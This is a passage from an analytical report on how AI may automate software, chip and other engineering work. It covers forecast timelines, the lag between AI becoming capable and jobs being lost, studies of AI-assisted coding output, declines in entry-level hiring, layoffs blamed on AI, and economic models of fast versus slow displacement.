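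### Why a tenfold faster design step doesn't give a tenfold faster chip

HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* puts the usual time from concept to tape-out at two to three years for a high-performance chip. Jalapeño's dates suggest about another year from tape-out to use. If the team started in mid-2024 and took 16 months, tape-out came in late 2025. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI was testing the chip and planned to start using it later in the year.

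The example below takes 24 months to tape-out and 12 months afterwards. The split within each period is an assumption.

| Step | Months today | Months if all design is ten times faster | Months if verification stays slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification, code and layout | 12 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Verification | 12 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Manufacture | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Laboratory testing and preparation for use | 8 | 8 | 8 |
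| Total | 36 | 14.4 | 25.2 |

If AI made chip design, including verification, ten times faster, the whole project would be only 2.5 times faster, or 1.4 times if AI couldn't speed up verification. Even if design and verification took no time, the project would still take 12 months. A fault that forces new masks might add six months, four at the factory and two in the laboratory, which is more than twice as long as the faster design step would take. A company that saves a month by checking less therefore loses time on average if this raises the risk of such a fault by more than about 17 percentage points.

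The slow steps delay new chips much more than they protect chip designers' jobs, because the team can design the next chip while the factory makes the current one. If each design takes a tenth of the work, a company needs ten times as many designs to keep the same number of designers busy.

### The few dated forecasts

Almost nobody has published a date for AI that can do a chip designer's job, and none of the forecasters compared earlier gives one. Krishna and colleagues predict that teams will tape out the most complex chips in 3 to 6 months instead of 18 to 36, but they don't say by what year, and their company makes the tool that would do it. If manufacture and testing take another 12 months, the total time would fall from 30–48 months to 15–18.

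Other forecasts give rough limits. Cotra's forecast of mid-2032 and Greenblatt's of late 2034 are for AI that can also run factories and mines, so AI should be able to do a chip designer's desk work earlier. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be able to automate all white-collar work, including that desk work. Under that forecast, AI should be able to do chip design at about the same time as software engineering.

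The AI Futures Project's model includes AI speeding up AI software research, but leaves out AI designing better chips or building them faster. Those advances would make computing power grow faster than the model assumes, so AI would improve sooner. The AI Futures Project adjusts its forecasts to account for this. The adjustment hardly changes the date of the Automated Coder, but it shortens the time between that date and the arrival of AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task.

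Lifland shortens that wait by judgement. Halstead uses a rule that caps the wait in each simulated future at two, five or ten years, or leaves it uncapped, with equal odds for all four options. If the model produces a seven-year wait, half of the simulated futures keep it, a quarter cut it to five years and a quarter cut it to two, so the average falls to 5.25 years. The rule never shortens a wait of under two years, which makes sense, because a chip that AI starts designing on the first day would take more than a year to reach a data centre even in the fast example above. The rule is milder than Halstead's stated view that automated hardware research would make waits of more than five years quite unlikely.

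### Embedded, electrical and mechanical engineering

Embedded software runs inside products such as cars, medical devices and power equipment. AI can write it much as it writes other code, but safety standards require engineers to show where each piece came from and that it behaves the same way every time. For *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, Sun and Staron (2026) interviewed ten senior experts at four companies that were trying out AI tools. The companies already used AI to write tests and gave it access to the compiler so that it could correct its own mistakes. But engineers kept control, and one said that a developer "cannot just take the code" but has to rewrite it. The sample was small and the models have improved since, though certification rules change more slowly.

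Electrical engineers who design circuit boards can simulate much of their work, but a finished board still needs a prototype and tests for heat and interference. Mechanical engineers depend on physical tests even more. A software test takes seconds and costs almost nothing, while a test of whether a hinge survives 100,000 openings may need a machined part, a rig and several weeks. An AI can't learn from millions of such tests except in simulation, and a simulation's accuracy depends on the measurements used to build it.

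### Who is exposed first

In this forecast, AI replaces software engineers first, particularly those whose work a program can check. Chip engineers who write and verify RTL code are probably next, perhaps only a year or two later, since their work is digital and agents already succeed at about half of some demanding tasks. Verification engineers are safer than RTL writers while agents remain poor at finding faults, but verification is the largest share of the work, so companies have the most to gain from automating it. Chip architects should keep their jobs longer. Krishna and colleagues expect senior designers to spend less time operating tools and more on judgement.

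Demand may soften AI's effect on jobs. Huxiu reports that about 53% of chip companies struggle to hire people who know advanced design tools, and that the industry spends over $80 billion a year on engineers. Cheaper design could also make chips worthwhile for products that sell in small numbers. This is weak evidence for a job forecast, because the newsletter is written for investors and the shortage could end quickly if AI learns to operate the tools.

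AI threatens embedded engineers' coding more than their certification work. Mechanical engineers probably face the least near-term risk, though this ranking is based on how slowly they can test their work, not on any measured success rate for AI. Those who spend most of their time on drawings and simulations face a risk closer to that of chip designers.

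## From capable AI to lost jobs

The engineers whose work AI can do first won't necessarily be the first to lose their jobs, because job losses also depend on when employers act. The capability date is when AI can do a defined body of engineering work, displacement is the resulting loss of jobs or openings, and the lag is the time between them. A bank might take eight years to trust AI with its payment system. The lag is negative if executives cut staff because they expect capable AI soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think capable AI won't cause mass displacement of software engineers at all.

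### Why deciding and delivering might stay human

Narayanan and Kapoor describe software work as a sandwich with three layers. Deciding covers framing the problem, specifying what to build and planning. Executing covers designing and writing the code, and delivering covers testing, integration, release and maintenance. They cite a 2019 paper in which the share of developers' time spent coding ranged from 9% to 61%, depending on the study. According to Fortune (2026), Narayanan told a conference in July that executing has always been only about a third of the job, and that the other two layers are probably growing because being able to produce code quickly makes it easier to start projects. If AI removes a third of the work, an engineer can do 50% more in the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has already produced most of that gain, so even an AI that wrote perfect code instantly would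 change little from here.

They also explain why better models won't take over the rest. Deciding what to build means weighing users' needs, the market, a company's priorities and sometimes regulation. AI will make more of these decisions over time. But once it can make a decision well, every competitor can get the same answer, so people move on to harder decisions that still give a company an edge. Delivering software requires someone to answer for failures. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society can choose to keep people accountable, through law and shared norms, even if AI becomes reliable enough to release software alone. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting.

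Laurie Voss (2026), who works in AI evaluation, assumes the opposite in *We are all Product Engineers now*. Voss agrees that agents are still mediocre at reviewing, testing, releasing and running software, but sees nothing that would stop them from learning these tasks. On tests built from real bugs, the best models went from fixing about 50% to about 95% in two years. On the harder tests that replaced those, they fix about 59%. Voss expects agents to take over review and maintenance soon, followed by release and scaling up. That would leave people to work out what customers want, define what counts as good, and perhaps make software pleasant to use.

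Voss still expects plenty of work for developers, because he thinks the demand for software has no practical limit. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people must stay accountable, but they don't say how many people that takes. Five engineers could answer for a payment system that a hundred once built. The crane comparison also suggests fewer workers, since one operator lifts what used to take a gang of labourers. One of their reasons for keeping people in the delivering layer is that today's AI is too unreliable to release critical code unsupervised, which better models could fix. The other reason depends on laws and norms, and some countries and industries may choose weaker ones.

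### How much of the extra code reaches users

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged.) The company put no limit on spending for AI tools, so this was close to a best case. Developers went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, but this took ten months.

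AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and his colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they began using AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. They estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026 and could have come from better models, AI review or something unrelated. Starting to use AI added about 12%, and most of the gain came later, as developers kept using it. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

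The company now had three times as many pull requests to review and only one and a half times as many reviewers, so it gave much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. Developers did not have to undo changes more often, but that measure doesn't capture slower damage, such as code that nobody on the team understands.

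These results support Voss on one point. Narayanan and Kapoor count verification among the work that resists AI, yet this company handed much of it to AI within months. Nobody has shown that the AI reviewed as well as the people it replaced, and elsewhere people still do much of the reviewing. In a survey of 239 people for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

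In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the extra code through to finished products, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today use it privately. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

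| Measure of output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Commits (saved changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect by people's limited capacity to review and release what AI writes. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. As a simplified example, suppose the two count equally at one stage of production:

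finished work = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, finished work is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises finished work by 21%, and an infinite amount of code raises it by only 26%. That ceiling disappears if AI also takes over the half that people do, because both quantities can then grow. So the low elasticity fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the present without ruling out Voss's forecast. The effect on releases has also grown with each generation of tools, from 10% with autocomplete alone to 30% with all three.

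Chen and Stratton found much the same inside companies. AI agents raised the number of lines of code by 30%, but the researchers could rule out a rise of more than 12% in completed tasks. They found no significant effect on jobs either, although their estimate for engineers is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 13.8%.

### When cheaper software means more engineers

If each engineer can build more, companies may need more or fewer engineers, depending on how much more software customers want when the price falls. Suppose 100 engineers build 100 programs a year. AI doubles what each of them can build, and competition halves the price. If customers then want 300 programs a year, the industry needs 150 engineers. If they want 150, it needs 75. Employment stays at 100 only if customers want 200.

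Narayanan and Kapoor expect software employment to rise. Farm employment collapsed when machines made farming efficient because people can eat only so much. The amount of software, by contrast, has grown about a millionfold, and a modern car runs on something like a hundred million lines of code. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a study by two Federal Reserve economists, leaves open whether employment will rise or fall. Crane and Soto think growth is more likely in the long run than in the short run, because businesses need time to adapt and develop new products. Employment could therefore fall for several years and then recover, but the recovery would do little to help people who graduate during the decline.

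Consumer software shows an early sign that demand may not grow with supply. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that phone apps compete for a fixed amount of attention, while companies still have many processes to automate. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, so it can't test their argument.

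Extra demand protects engineers only while each new program needs some of their time. If AI makes an engineer 20 times as productive, which is Kokotajlo's figure for the arrival of the Automated Coder, customers must want 20 times as much software to keep every engineer busy. If AI can do the whole job, extra demand mostly increases spending on computing power.

### The offshoring forecasts of the 2000s

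American programmers have faced a forecast like this before. In 2002 the consultancy Forrester Research predicted that 3.3 million US service jobs would move abroad by 2015, about 473,000 of them in computing. In 2007 the economist Alan Blinder ranked occupations by how easily they could move abroad and put computer programmers first.

The forecasts were right about programmers and wrong about software work as a whole. The number of programmers fell by about three quarters between the early 2000s and the mid-2020s, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and offshoring was probably one cause. Over the same period employers hired far more software developers, who now outnumber programmers about fourteen to one. A contractor in Bangalore could write code from a specification, but someone close to the customer usually had to write the specification and check the result. Narayanan and Kapoor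 expect roughly the same to happen with AI.

The comparison is only mildly reassuring. The programmers' decline took two decades, which gave people time to retrain or retire. Indian programmers' wages also rose as foreign companies competed for them, and each new programmer took years to train. But a company can run as many copies of an AI as its computers can handle, and AI is getting better at the rest of the job too.

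### Fewer openings for young engineers

The best evidence of displacement so far concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) analysed records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, according to GPA's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment*. The paper compared workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service, with workers of the same age in less exposed occupations.

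Their August update, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), puts the exposed group 19% behind in June 2026, up from 15% in July 2025. Employment in the exposed group fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. The gap is wider than that because employment in the other group grew by about 10% (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment in the whole sample rose by about 6%.

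The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people. An example shows why a small adjustment affects newcomers first. Suppose a firm has 100 engineers, 15% of whom leave each year, and it hires newcomers to replace them. If AI lets the firm manage with 90 engineers next year, it hires 5 newcomers instead of 15. Its workforce shrinks by 10% and its hiring by two thirds, without any layoffs. If it instead stops hiring altogether, it has about 61 engineers after three years.

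Job postings fit this pattern. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported in October that US software listings had risen 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment among young developers had fallen 20%. Voss cites the investment firm SignalFire, which found that entry-level hiring at big technology companies had fallen 65% since 2019, while engineers made up a larger share of hires. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar declines in hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the US and UK.

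A gap between young and experienced workers can open because companies employ more senior staff, even if young people aren't losing jobs. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) used 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They identified companies that had adopted AI by looking for job advertisements that involved using it, then compared those companies' foreign branches with similar branches of other firms. Juniors' share of the workforce fell at the adopters' branches, but mainly because the branches employed more senior staff. Chandar also worked on the payroll study, so the results probably differ because of the data and the comparison, not because the researchers hold opposing views. The international study compares firms that use AI with firms that don't, while the payroll study compares occupations across the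 US economy.

### AI, interest rates or over-hiring

Young engineers would have struggled after 2022 even without AI. Interest rates rose, the pandemic boom in online services ended, and cryptocurrency prices crashed, as The Decoder points out. Software job postings had peaked before ChatGPT existed, according to *Good Night, and Good Luck* (Pallás, 2026), so AI can't have caused the first part of their fall.

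Crane and Soto tried to separate AI from these other shocks. They used the US government's monthly household survey to count "coders". This broad group makes up about 3.7% of American workers and includes web developers, database administrators and physicists. The number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and about 1% a year afterwards.

They then calculated how many coders there would be if coders had remained the same share of each industry's staff. On that assumption, a software company that shrinks by 10% because of high interest rates would lose about 10% of its coders and 10% of its accountants. Even after accounting for such industry-wide changes, the number of coders grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT. The number was still rising, although The Decoder reported the slowdown as a 3-point annual fall. Over roughly three years of data,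 the slowdown amounts to about half a million fewer jobs than the earlier pattern would have produced.

The main weakness in this method is that over-hiring could also explain the result. If companies hired too many coders during the pandemic but about the right number of accountants, the correction would lower coders' share of the staff even if AI had no effect. The slowdown also began in late 2022, when AI was doing little engineering work, though some managers may have slowed hiring because they expected AI to improve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI solved 4.4% of the problems on SWE-bench in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024.

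Interest rates and the pandemic are less convincing explanations for the gap among young workers. The gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates peaked, and young workers in exposed jobs had already lost their pandemic gains by November 2022. It also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so a slump in technology is an unlikely cause, but this also means the result isn't only about programmers.

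The same researchers say they can't establish from their data how much AI contributed. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Interest rates and over-hiring probably explain most of the slowdown in 2022 and 2023, while AI probably explains a growing part of the shortage of openings since then.

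There is no sign of mass unemployment among developers. *The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026) finds that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average salary was slightly up, at about $148,000.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Two counts of AI layoffs in the United States give shares that differ by a factor of about a hundred. New York's layoff notices include a box for "technological innovation or automation", and employers who tick it must name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked the box, according to National Law Review. Nespresso later ticked it in a notice covering about 0.2% of the workers laid off. Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, found that employers had cited AI for 142,393 US cuts in 2026 by the end of November.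 That was 21% of all cuts, and the number was up from 54,694 at the same point in 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

The counts cover different places and periods, but much of the difference probably comes from the employer's audience. Executives announce layoffs to investors, who may prefer a story about AI to one about falling sales. In a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of US hiring managers admitted to emphasizing AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes, because people received it better than financial trouble. An employer that fills in a state form gains nothing by mentioning AI. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that the state needs to give specific guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory. Challenger's count is therefore probably too high and New York's too low.

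Individual layoffs linked to AI often look like weaker evidence of displacement once the details are known. Snap cut about 1,000 jobs in April, and its chief executive gave AI as the main reason. But an activist investor had been demanding savings, and 150 of the jobs were in various roles in the augmented reality division, whereas cuts caused by AI should fall on programmers across the company. Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, and the press connected the cuts to its new deals with AI companies, but its chief executive said none of it had to do with AI. Jobs that a company would have cut anyway don't count as displacement by AI, whatever reason it gives.

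Other companies cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work later. If a company dismisses a fifth of its engineers in 2026 because it expects capable AI in 2028, the lag is minus two years. In a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives, which Narayanan and Kapoor also cite, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 39% had made small or moderate ones. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. Some of the 21% may have attributed ordinary cost-cutting to AI, but the tenfold difference suggests that in most companies, expectations of AI are rising faster than its use.

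Job cuts made in anticipation of AI are also spreading beyond technology firms. Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of the firm that counts job cuts, told Giella that the employers citing AI in November included insurers and makers of consumer products, which tied the cuts to long-term plans. A company that cuts too early loses people who understood its systems and may have to rehire. Its former engineers have still lost their jobs, even if AI turns out to be five years away from being able to do their work.

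Engineers can also lose their jobs when AI reduces demand for their company's product, even if it does none of their work. Chegg, which sold homework help, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answered each other's questions, both laid off staff after AI reduced demand in this way. A forecast of when the Automated Coder will arrive would not predict when such layoffs happen.

### How long the lag might be

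Several things slow employers down after AI becomes capable. Chen and Stratton describe how a company must gather information, get security and legal approval and run a small trial before it adopts a tool. Developers then have to learn to use it well, which took most of a year at the company that He and colleagues studied. Adoption takes even longer with old code, which most banks, insurers and government offices run on. The computers that businesses bought from the 1970s to the 1990s likewise raised productivity only after companies reorganized their work around them. Employers who prefer not to lay people off must also wait for staff to leave.

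Cost could add to the delay, because an AI that can replace an engineer may at first cost as much as one. Spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool at the company in the study, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. That is about $10,300 a year, or 7% of the average developer's salary. Unless AI becomes cheaper to use, another twentyfold rise would take it to about $205,000, more than the salary.

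A forecast of displacement has to combine the capability date and the lag because both are uncertain. Suppose displacement means that AI has eliminated a fifth of software jobs, and that the capability date has a 30% chance of being 2027, a 40% chance of being 2029 and a 30% chance of being 2033. These odds are close to Halstead's August forecast for the next few years but leave out his long tail. Suppose also that the lag has a 25% chance of being one year, a 50% chance of being four years and a 25% chance of being eight. One year might suit companies that already use AI heavily, and eight might suit regulated ones with old systems. The lag odds are assumptions, since nobody has measured this lag for software engineers. If the capability date and the lag are independent, the chance of each combination is the product of their chances.

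| Capability date | Lag of 1 year (25%) | Lag of 4 years (50%) | Lag of 8 years (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 (30%) | 2028: 7.5% | 2031: 15% | 2035: 7.5% |
| 2029 (40%) | 2030: 10% | 2033: 20% | 2037: 10% |
| 2033 (30%) | 2034: 7.5% | 2037: 15% | 2041: 7.5% |

Adding up the cells in date order gives a 7.5% chance of displacement by the end of 2028, 32.5% by the end of 2031, 52.5% by the end of 2033 and 67.5% by the end of 2036, so the median is 2033. The same forecaster gives a 70% chance that AI will be capable by the end of 2029, when the chance of displacement is still 7.5%.

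If there is a 30% chance that Narayanan and Kapoor are right and displacement on this scale never comes, each of these totals has to be multiplied by 0.7. The chance of displacement by the end of 2028 then falls to about 5%, and the median moves to 2037.

Job losses would come sooner if employers cut staff in anticipation of capable AI. Suppose that in the 2029 case the quickest employers cut a year before AI is capable instead of a year after. Their 10% moves from 2030 to 2028, and the chance of job loss by the end of 2028 rises from 7.5% to 17.5%.

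The assumption that the arrival date and the lag are independent matters more than either of these changes. An AI that arrives as early as 2027 may have improved so fast that it can also review code, rewrite old systems and help companies adopt it. The AI Futures Project expects roughly this. If the 2027 case always comes with a one-year lag, the chance of displacement by the end of 2028 rises to 30%, but the median is still 2033.

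## Why the same job losses cost more in two years than in ten

An occupation can lose half its jobs without layoffs if it shrinks slowly enough, because people retire or change careers and employers don't replace them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that software engineering will shrink at all. If it does, how fast it shrinks will largely determine who is harmed and how much.

### How many layoffs attrition can prevent

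Suppose demand for engineers halves. If that takes two years, employment falls 29% a year, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about a half. If it takes ten years, employment falls 6.7% a year. Suppose also that 6% of engineers leave the occupation each year for their own reasons, and that employers hire nobody while demand is falling. Two years of departures remove 12% of the original workforce, and ten years remove 46%. Employers have to lay off the rest, which is 38% of the original workforce in the fast case and 4% in the slow one:

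layoffs = share of jobs lost − [1 − (1 − yearly exit rate)^years]

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that 4.8% of software developers will leave the occupation each year from 2024 to 2034, which is lower than 6%. That includes about 1.7% who will stop working and about 3.2% who will move to another occupation. The bureau's newest projections, for 2025 to 2035, imply a slightly lower rate for developers and testers together, 4.4% of the average workforce. They give 106,100 openings a year, of which about 18,500 come from growth and the other 87,600 replace people who leave.

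| Yearly exit rate | Where it comes from | Layoffs if demand halves in 2 years | Layoffs if demand halves in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | Developers and testers, newest projections | 41% | 14% |
| 4.8% | Software developers | 41% | 11% |
| 5.2% | Computer hardware engineers | 40% | 9% |
| 6% | Round assumption | 38% | 4% |
| 10.6% | All US occupations | 30% | None |

The exit rate matters a great deal in the slow case but hardly at all in the fast one, because few people leave within two years. At 4.8% a year, departures alone would shrink the workforce by a fifth in about four and a half years and halve it in about 14.

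The table assumes that employers put off all layoffs until the end. If they lay off some people every year instead, the slow case at 4.8% requires layoffs of 14% rather than 11%, because some of the people they dismiss early would have left later anyway.

A single firm can easily lose 15% of its engineers in a year, but most of them take a job at another firm. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational openings and separations* doesn't count such moves, which is why its 4.8% figure is much lower. The recruitment site Indeed's Hiring Lab found that software developers who changed jobs were among the least likely to leave their field. If every firm stops hiring at once, engineers have nowhere to move to, so far fewer people will leave a firm that relies on its usual turnover to shrink.

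The official departure rates could also be wrong for a shrinking occupation, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates them from past surveys. Engineers who see no future in the work may leave sooner. But a hiring freeze raises the average age of the workforce, and according to the bureau, younger workers tend to change occupation, while older ones tend to retire.

How long the fall in demand lasts is separate from when it starts, so a late capability date gives everyone more time to prepare but doesn't make the fall gradual. If demand holds steady until 2034 and then halves in two years, employers still need to lay off 41% of their engineers, unless they stop hiring before demand falls.

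### Incumbents and newcomers

The figures below apply the 4.8% rate to the 1,717,800 American software developers counted in 2025. They assume that without AI the occupation would have stayed the same size, with about 82,500 openings a year to replace people who leave. In the fast case, employers resume hiring after two years, but the occupation is then half the size and has only about 41,000 openings a year.

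| Over ten years | Demand halves in 2 years | Demand halves in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Developers laid off | 698,000 | 191,000 |
| Average layoffs a year while demand falls | 349,000 | 19,000 |
| Openings that newcomers lose | 495,000 | 825,000 |

Slow displacement mainly hurts people who never get hired into the field, while fast displacement also puts hundreds of thousands of experienced engineers with mortgages out of work. Hiring of young workers has been weak since 2022, with no comparable fall among experienced ones. That could be the early years of a slow decline or the first months of a fast one, since employers usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone.

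Newcomers as a group do worse in the slow case. Someone who starts a degree in 2026 would graduate in 2030, when the occupation would still be shrinking and not hiring. In the fast case, hiring would have resumed by then at half its old rate.

The number of layoffs each year matters as much as the total, because other occupations can absorb only so many people at a time. In *Too Fast to Adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) models an economy in which workers who lose routine jobs must pass through a retraining system of limited capacity. In the model, faster AI adoption displaces the same number of workers in a shorter period. The retraining system can't take them all, and some give up and leave the labour force for good.

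Two occupations close to software show how tight the limit could be. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 23,400 openings a year for data scientists and 16,000 for information security analysts. In the slow case, 19,000 laid-off developers a year would compete for these 39,400 openings. In the fast case, there would be 349,000 a year, and even if they took every opening, about 619,000 would still be looking for work after two years. If they then also took the 41,000 developer jobs that open each year, it would take nearly eight more years for all of them to find work. Engineers could look in other occupations too, but they would also face competition from other applicants for these jobs.

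### What the economic models assume

Economists have built several models of how fast an economy should adopt a technology that replaces workers. Their conclusions differ mainly because they assume different things about how quickly workers can move to other jobs and whether workers can borrow while they do.

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) models the economy as a set of islands, each representing one kind of job. On some islands, a machine arrives that can do the work, and its cost keeps falling. The wages of workers who stay there fall with it. Each year a fixed share of these workers move to other islands, where wages are rising. That share reflects how long it takes to find another job or learn new skills. Everyone gains eventually, but workers who move late have years of low pay first.

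The researchers calibrated the model to American routine jobs, such as clerical and factory work, after 1985. The observed wage losses imply that only 2.7% of workers a year moved out of the disrupted jobs. At that rate, about three quarters of workers are still in those jobs after ten years. Income for these workers fell 12% between 1985 and 2000 and took until 2025 to recover.

Lehr and Restrepo also compare four cases, which differ in whether workers can borrow against their future wages and whether they share the risk of being among the last to move to other work. Displacement hurts most when workers can do neither. That is realistic for many households, since the median American household had only $1,714 in liquid savings in 2010. A developer earning the median wage of $135,980 probably has more, so the same fall in income should do less harm, though a recent graduate with student debt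 may be no better able to absorb it than a clerk.

They found that a temporary tax on the new technology would have helped displaced workers while reducing output only slightly, but slower progress in the technology itself would not have made Americans better off overall, even without the tax. The economy loses little when companies use a better machine slightly less, but it loses everything the machine would have produced if it doesn't exist yet. Faster progress is most likely to be better if the incomes of affected and unaffected workers stay close, workers can move quickly, and the technology improves slowly at first.

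A two-year collapse in demand for engineers would not meet the last two of these conditions. The closest case in the paper is Colombia, which cut its tariffs by 37.5% over two years starting in 1990. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that about 3% of the affected workers could move to other work each year, and that the abrupt cut would have been the best policy only if that share had been 20%.

In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) also rely on slow retraining and limited borrowing, but they conclude that firms automate too fast even on efficiency grounds, leaving fairness aside. Firms and displaced workers value future income differently. Suppose automation costs $100 of income now and returns $115 in two years. A firm that can borrow at 5% gains, because it would repay only about $110. An engineer who has lost a job and can borrow only on a credit card at 20% would repay $144, so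 the later gain doesn't make up for the earlier loss. Beraja and Zorzi argue that firms ignore how automation lowers workers' incomes early in the transition, just when those workers run out of ways to borrow.

In their model, firms automate considerably faster than is optimal, and slowing to the optimal speed raises welfare by 4%. Much of that gain remains when the government also provides generous social insurance. If engineers could find equivalent work at once, or borrow as cheaply as their employers, firms would have no reason to automate too fast. The result concerns how fast firms adopt a technology, so it is compatible with Lehr and Restrepo's finding that slower invention doesn't help.

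Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, study a different cause of slow transitions, in which the technology is ready but workers lack the skills to use it. They compare the spread of manufacturing technology in the United States after 1900 with that of computing after 1980, using census records of men aged 16 to 64. Employment in the occupations most tied to manufacturing grew quickly, and older and younger workers moved into them in similar numbers. In the occupations most tied to computing, wages rose fast between 1980 and 2000, but employment only began to catch up after 2000, entirely through young people entering work.

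They attribute the difference to how closely the new jobs resembled the old ones. A farm worker in 1900 could do much of what a factory required, but few workers in 1980 had the skills that computing needed. In their model, slow adjustment reduces welfare because the benefits arrive late and go mostly to later generations. This loss would be about a third smaller if workers could move between the two kinds of work much more easily. The model treats each generation as one household, so it leaves out individuals who can't pay the rent while retraining.

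For engineers, the cost of a fast transition therefore depends on where the new jobs are. If AI creates work that resembles software engineering, such as specifying and checking what AI builds, experienced engineers could move into it within a few years, and a fast transition would cost much less. If the growing jobs are in nursing or electrical work, most engineers over 40 may never make the move, and even ten years would be a short time, since the computing transition took at least twenty.

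### What happened to workers in earlier transitions

Telephone operators are the best-known case of rapid automation within one occupation. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studies the period from 1920 to 1940, when AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switching in more than half of the American telephone network. Because cities switched at different dates, the paper compares young women's employment in cities that had just switched with that in cities that had not yet switched. It also uses linked census records to follow individual operators.

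Automation eliminated most operator jobs in the cities that switched. Later groups of young women were still about as likely to have a job as earlier ones, because secretarial and restaurant work grew. But women who were already operators were more likely, ten years later, to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a sudden change harms the people already in the occupation, but it also suggests that young people entering the workforce can do fairly well when other kinds of work are growing.

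Mass layoffs can reduce workers' earnings for years. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, used Pennsylvania records to compare long-serving workers who had left struggling firms with similar workers who had kept their jobs. Over the long term, those who had left earned an average of 25% less per year.

Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, found that men who lost their jobs in a mass layoff lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. Both figures discount later losses to their value at the time of the layoff.

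Gradual decline costs the average worker less than a mass layoff does. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2023) compared Swedes who worked in the mid-1980s in occupations that later shrank with similar Swedes in other occupations. Between 1986 and 2013, the first group earned 2–5% less in total, or about 7 to 17 months' pay. Those who started out among the lowest earners in their occupation lost 8–11%. The 2–5% average includes many people who never lost a job, while the mass-layoff studies include only people who did.

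Lehr and Restrepo use two American studies that make the same kind of comparison. The incomes of workers who held routine jobs in 1985 grew 16% less by 2007 than those of comparable workers. The average worker in an industry exposed to Chinese imports lost half a year's earnings between 1992 and 2007. That is about 3% of sixteen years' pay, which is within the Swedish range.

The mass-layoff figures allow a rough estimate for developers. If each laid-off developer lost 1.4 years' pay at the median wage, the 698,000 layoffs in the two-year case would cost about $133 billion, and the 191,000 in the ten-year case about $36 billion. The same halving of demand would then cost existing developers about four times as much in two years as in ten. If the two-year case also counted as a bad time to lose a job, the loss would be 2.8 years' pay each, or $266 billion in total, about seven times the ten-year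 cost.

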